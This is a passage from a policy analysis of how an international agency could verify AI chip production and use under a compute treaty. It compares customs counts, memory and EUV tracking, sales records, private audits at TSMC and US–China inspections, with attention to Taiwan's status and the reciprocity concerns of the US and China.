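Governments that import AI chips could report each shipment to the agency from their own customs records, without Taipei's help. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for surges in imports beyond what a region's declared data centres need. They cite the American programme Blue Lantern as a precedent. Its officials check the buyers of exported military equipment before and after delivery.

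Ordinary customs data would not be enough. Customs codes usually group AI chips with other processors, and a chip inside a server may appear only as part of a computer. Importers would have to declare the number of AI chips in each shipment and their serial numbers. Ten thousand chips would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, which would be hard to get past customs unnoticed, but loose chips take up far less room.

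Foreign customs officers would also see only finished chips or servers, because the earlier stages take place in Taiwan. More than 300 companies there cover every stage from design to packaging and testing, according to the Stimson Center. Even chips made in Arizona go to Taiwan for packaging. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta then assemble most of the world's AI servers, partly on the island. Customs officers could not tell how many wafers TSMC had started or how many chips had failed testing, and they would miss any chips that stayed in Taiwan.

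The agency could then count the chips again in data centres, check their serial numbers against the owner's declaration, and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start such inspections immediately. But inspectors would also have to search the buildings. Baker notes that an owner could hide chips in plain sight in a server room, in a part of the building that supposedly has none, or in a secret room, and could move them during the inspection.

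Undeclared data centres are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show how much outsiders can already find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are counted in China's share, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI identified the buildings that house the chips for only 15 percent of the 20.2 million, but it was looking only for large sites, so an agency with inspectors could do better.

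Satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Under the assumptions of the earlier diversion example, a site just below that size would need 29 days to reach 10^25 operations, nearly ten months to reach 10^26 and eight years to reach 10^27. An agency that relied on finding data centres might therefore be able to enforce a limit of 10^27, but not one of 10^25. Even the higher limit might be unenforceable if a cheat could train one model across ten hidden sites, which would cut the eight years to less than ten months. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres partly because such distributed training is improving.

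Without a count at the foundry, the search for hidden chips would also never end, because more chips could disappear every month. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an agency that tracks every new chip has to find the hidden ones only once, when the treaty begins.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check large-scale uses of AI chips, and most of them would work without access to a foundry. Inspectors could attach devices to a data centre's network cables or power supply to check what its chips are doing. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies could reveal hidden sites. The main exception is security features built into the chips, because the agency would have to trust the chips' manufacturer. Inspectors might one day take a chip from a data centre in any country and compare a scan of it with the chip's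 published design, but the paper lists this comparison as an unsolved problem.

These counts would need the consent of the governments that import the chips and host the data centres. Taipei would have to agree only to inspections of data centres in Taiwan. Beijing would have to open its own data centres, but would not have to accept any wording about Taiwan.

### Tracking machines and memory

An agency could also estimate production from what goes into a foundry. ASML could report every sale and transfer of an EUV machine, and its service engineers could confirm that the machines were still in place. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds controls on materials such as silicon wafers, and surveillance to detect the construction of new plants.

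These measures are good at preventing secret foundries. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can currently make frontier AI chips in a covert plant, because such a plant would be too large and complex, and expect this to hold in the coming years. But tracking the machines does little to detect unrecorded output from known plants, which is the bigger risk in Taiwan.

Suppose an EUV machine exposes 200 wafers an hour and each wafer needs 20 exposures. If the machine never stopped, it could handle 7,200 wafers in a 30-day month. It would handle 5,760 if it ran 80 percent of the time and 5,400 if it ran 75 percent. An uncertainty of five percentage points about one machine's running time therefore amounts to 360 wafers a month, or about 18,000 working chips, nearly twice the number in the diversion example. TSMC also uses the same machines to make phone chips.

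Tracking EUV machines would reveal even less about China's own production, because SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips without them. It uses older lithography machines, which are much more common and also make many ordinary chips.

Counting high-bandwidth memory would give a better estimate. An H100 contains five working stacks of it, so a packaging plant that received five million stacks should produce about a million chips. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory in South Korea, where inspectors could count it without raising the question of Taiwan's status, although Micron also makes memory in Taiwan. The estimate could still miss some chips. If the packaging plant reported that 2 percent of the stacks had broken when only 1 percent had, the spare stacks would be enough for 10,000 chips. The Korean figures would also leave out the high-bandwidth memory that Chinese companies are developing.

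Tracking machines and memory would need the consent of the supplier countries, mainly the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States. But a rule that made sales subject to approval could bring Taiwan back into the dispute. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, even sales of chipmaking machines between parties need the consensus of the Executive Council, which would let Beijing block ASML's deliveries to TSMC. A rule that only required suppliers to report their sales would avoid this.

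### Comparing sales records

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are American companies, so Washington could require them to report how many wafers they buy from TSMC, how many working chips they receive and who gets them. The agency could compare these figures with the records of server makers and data centre owners. For each type of chip, the number expected from the wafers would have to match the number sold, in stock or scrapped.

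An advantage of this method is that TSMC and its customers check each other, because customers do not want to pay for wafers they never received and TSMC does not want to give wafers away. To hide a batch, they would have to cooperate or keep a second set of books.

However, accurate sales records can still fail to identify the final recipient. TSMC knew that it was selling to Sophgo, but apparently not that the chips would end up with Huawei. Many of the chips smuggled into China were probably also first sold legitimately. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, but concede that buyers could use shell companies to evade this.

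Sales records are even less useful if a government is cheating. Washington could order Nvidia to leave chips for a secret military project out of its reports, and Beijing could do the same with Huawei. The South Korean memory figures would make false American records riskier, because someone would have to explain where the extra memory went. China's supply chain has fewer independent records, since more of its suppliers answer to Beijing.

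Washington, Beijing and the governments of other large buyers would have to consent. Taipei would have to consent only if the agency also wanted the accounts of TSMC or Taiwanese server makers.

### Private audits under contract

TSMC could instead hire private auditors to do some of the work that inspectors would do. The auditors would count wafers and check scrap, and the agency would receive a certificate and monthly totals. The agency could require declared data centres to install only chips from audited plants, which would give TSMC a strong commercial reason to take part.

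Export controls already give private companies a similar role. In January 2025, after the Sophgo case, the United States issued a rule requiring foundries to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer or packaging company confirmed otherwise. The companies carry out these checks themselves because American law requires it.

A contract would be a weaker basis for audits. TSMC could end it, and the auditor could not search another company's warehouse or compel anyone to answer questions. An auditor paid by TSMC might also be reluctant to report a problem. The agency could instead choose the auditor and pay it from a charge on every chip, but the auditor would then start to look like an international inspector.

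Although this design formally needs only TSMC's consent, Taipei would in practice also have to agree, because an auditor who reported production details abroad could break Taiwan's laws on technology secrets. TSMC's customers would want a say in what the auditor could see. Beijing could not stop the contract, but it could refuse to trust the results, especially if TSMC hired an American firm. Beijing might still find audits easier to accept than a trilateral agreement like the nuclear one, since no international body would have to sign anything with Taipei.

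### A US–China arrangement

Washington and Beijing could also inspect each other without an international agency. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union verified their arms control treaties themselves. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed 18 inspections a year. Wasil and colleagues consider it a useful model because inspectors had specific things to count. A similar arrangement for AI could allow Americans to visit Chinese data centres and SMIC's plants, and Chinese inspectors to visit American data centres and TSMC's plants in Arizona.

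This design needs the fewest signatures and avoids any decision about Taiwan's membership. But neither side could inspect the Taiwanese plants that supply most of America's AI chips. The design would also leave out American companies' data centres in other countries unless those countries admitted Chinese inspectors.

The 1987 US-Soviet missile treaty dealt with a similar problem, because some of the American missiles were in Western Europe. Washington made a separate agreement in which its allies let Soviet inspectors visit the bases. The equivalent today would be Taipei letting Chinese officials into TSMC, and Taipei has already refused to consider letting them into its chemical plants. A bilateral treaty would therefore either leave out Taiwan's foundries or need third-party inspectors.

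### Waiting for the foundries to move

The problem would shrink if TSMC made more of its AI chips outside Taiwan. The company's largest project abroad is in Arizona, where its first plant has mass-produced 4-nanometre chips since late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). Handel Jones's estimate of 30,000 wafers a month is still the best available figure for the site's output.

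TSMC's second Arizona plant should start mass production in the third quarter of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday*. It will be the first TSMC plant outside Taiwan to make 3-nanometre chips, according to a Taiwanese report, People News' *川普盛讚魏哲家「大人物」 台積電2650億美元布局曝最新進度*. The third plant will use the 2-nanometre process and its successor, A16, and TSMC plans to start installing equipment there in September 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). The fourth plant and the site's first advanced packaging plant are in early construction.

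Japan will add much less. On 16 October 2026, the Japanese government approved production of 3-nanometre chips at TSMC's second plant in Kumamoto, according to UDN's *熊本二廠 台積3奈米製程獲准*. Production should start in December 2028 at 6,000 wafers a month, about 2 percent of Taiwan's current advanced output. According to The Tribune's *TSMC plans 3nm semiconductor manufacturing at second Japan factory*, TSMC says its plans there depend on demand and government support. The first Kumamoto plant makes older chips and, under a revised plan, will concentrate on the 22- to 28-nanometre generations.

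The German plant, in Dresden, is irrelevant to leading AI chips. It will make chips of the 12-nanometre generation and older, mainly for cars, according to finanzen.at's *Richtfest für neue Dresdner ESMC-Mikrochip-Fabrik* (2026). TSMC expects to start installing production equipment there in the second half of 2027.

The Trump administration wants chip production to move to the United States faster. Under a US–Taiwan trade agreement of January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taipei agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center. The administration's goal is for domestic plants to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. Taiwan has said it would be "impossible" to move 40 percent of its chip capacity to the United States, which is a different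 and probably much harder target.

TSMC is also expanding quickly in Taiwan. UDN's *德國廠2027年底投產？* (2026) reported that the company plans 13 advanced foundries and packaging plants there over the next few years, compared with five or six plants abroad. New 3-nanometre plants in Tainan should start production in 2027 and 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). TSMC expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027.

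Taiwan will therefore probably still make most of the world's leading AI chips in 2030. TSMC plans to have ten foundries in Arizona. If each matched Jones's estimate for the first, the ten would make about 300,000 wafers a month, as many as Taiwan makes on advanced processes today. But most of them are years from production, and by then Taiwan's output will have grown too.

Even if much of Taiwan's chip production moved abroad, an agency would still need checks in Taiwan. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If Taiwan's advanced output fell by 90%, it would still be at least 25,000 wafers a month, more than the entire output of the plant in the diversion example. But the move would make it easier for an agency to exclude plants that refused inspection, because the rest of the world could buy more of its chips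 elsewhere. Taiwan's government would then have more reason to accept inspectors, though it would have less power to set the terms of inspection.

### The reciprocity objection

Beijing could reasonably call the treaty one-sided if inspectors could visit the plants that make Huawei's AI chips but not those in Taiwan, which make most American chips. Inspections in Arizona would cover only a minority of American chips. Beijing could complain that the treaty let American buyers hide chips that Chinese buyers had to declare. It could not easily complain that foreign plants had escaped inspection, because it says that Taiwan is part of China.

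Washington could reply that the agency has other ways to count Taiwan's chips. They pass through American designers, South Korean memory makers and foreign customs offices, while Huawei's chips can go from a Chinese foundry to a Chinese data centre without leaving the country. Unequal inspections might therefore give both sides similar certainty. The technical argument is good, but Beijing would want direct access to the American and South Korean records before accepting it.

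Exempting every foundry would be fairer in theory, and Beijing might like it because it would keep American inspectors out of SMIC. But it would make secret production easier, especially in mainland China, where outsiders have the fewest other records to check. Washington would probably refuse. Any exemption for TSMC would also mean dropping Scher and colleagues' ban on making AI chips in unmonitored plants, because the ban would otherwise cut off most of the world's supply.

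| Design | What it would miss | Whose consent it needs | Risk of a one-sided treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs and data centre counts | Smuggled chips, small hidden data centres, chips that stay in Taiwan | Importing countries and data centre hosts | Low if no foundry is inspected, but chips made and used in China never cross a border |
| Tracking machines and memory | Small amounts of unrecorded output, most of China's own production | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States | Covers Taiwan's suppliers better than China's |
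| Comparing sales records | False buyers, resales, chips that a government orders companies to hide | Governments of designers and large buyers | American and allied records are easier to compare with each other than Chinese ones |
| Private audits at TSMC | Anything outside the contract, or that the auditor fails to report | TSMC, Taipei in practice, and TSMC's customers | High if official inspectors visit SMIC |
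| US–China inspections | Output in Taiwan, data centres in other countries | Washington and Beijing | High, because China's foundries are on the mainland and most of America's suppliers are not |
| Waiting for foundries to move | Most leading AI chips until at least 2030 | TSMC and the host countries, with Taipei's cooperation | Falls as production moves to the United States |

An agency could combine several of these designs, using memory deliveries, sales records and data centre counts to estimate a rough total for Taiwan's AI chips. That might be enough for a treaty that limited only the very largest training runs, but a treaty that restricted clusters of more than 16 chips would need much more accurate figures.

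The agency could also answer the reciprocity objection by using private auditors at every foundry, including those of SMIC, Samsung and Intel. TSMC would then face the same checks as its Chinese rivals, and no official inspector would have to enter any foundry. But auditors in China might be less free to report what they found. In 2023, Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained five of its employees. Washington would want guarantees for the auditors at SMIC before it accepted their figures.
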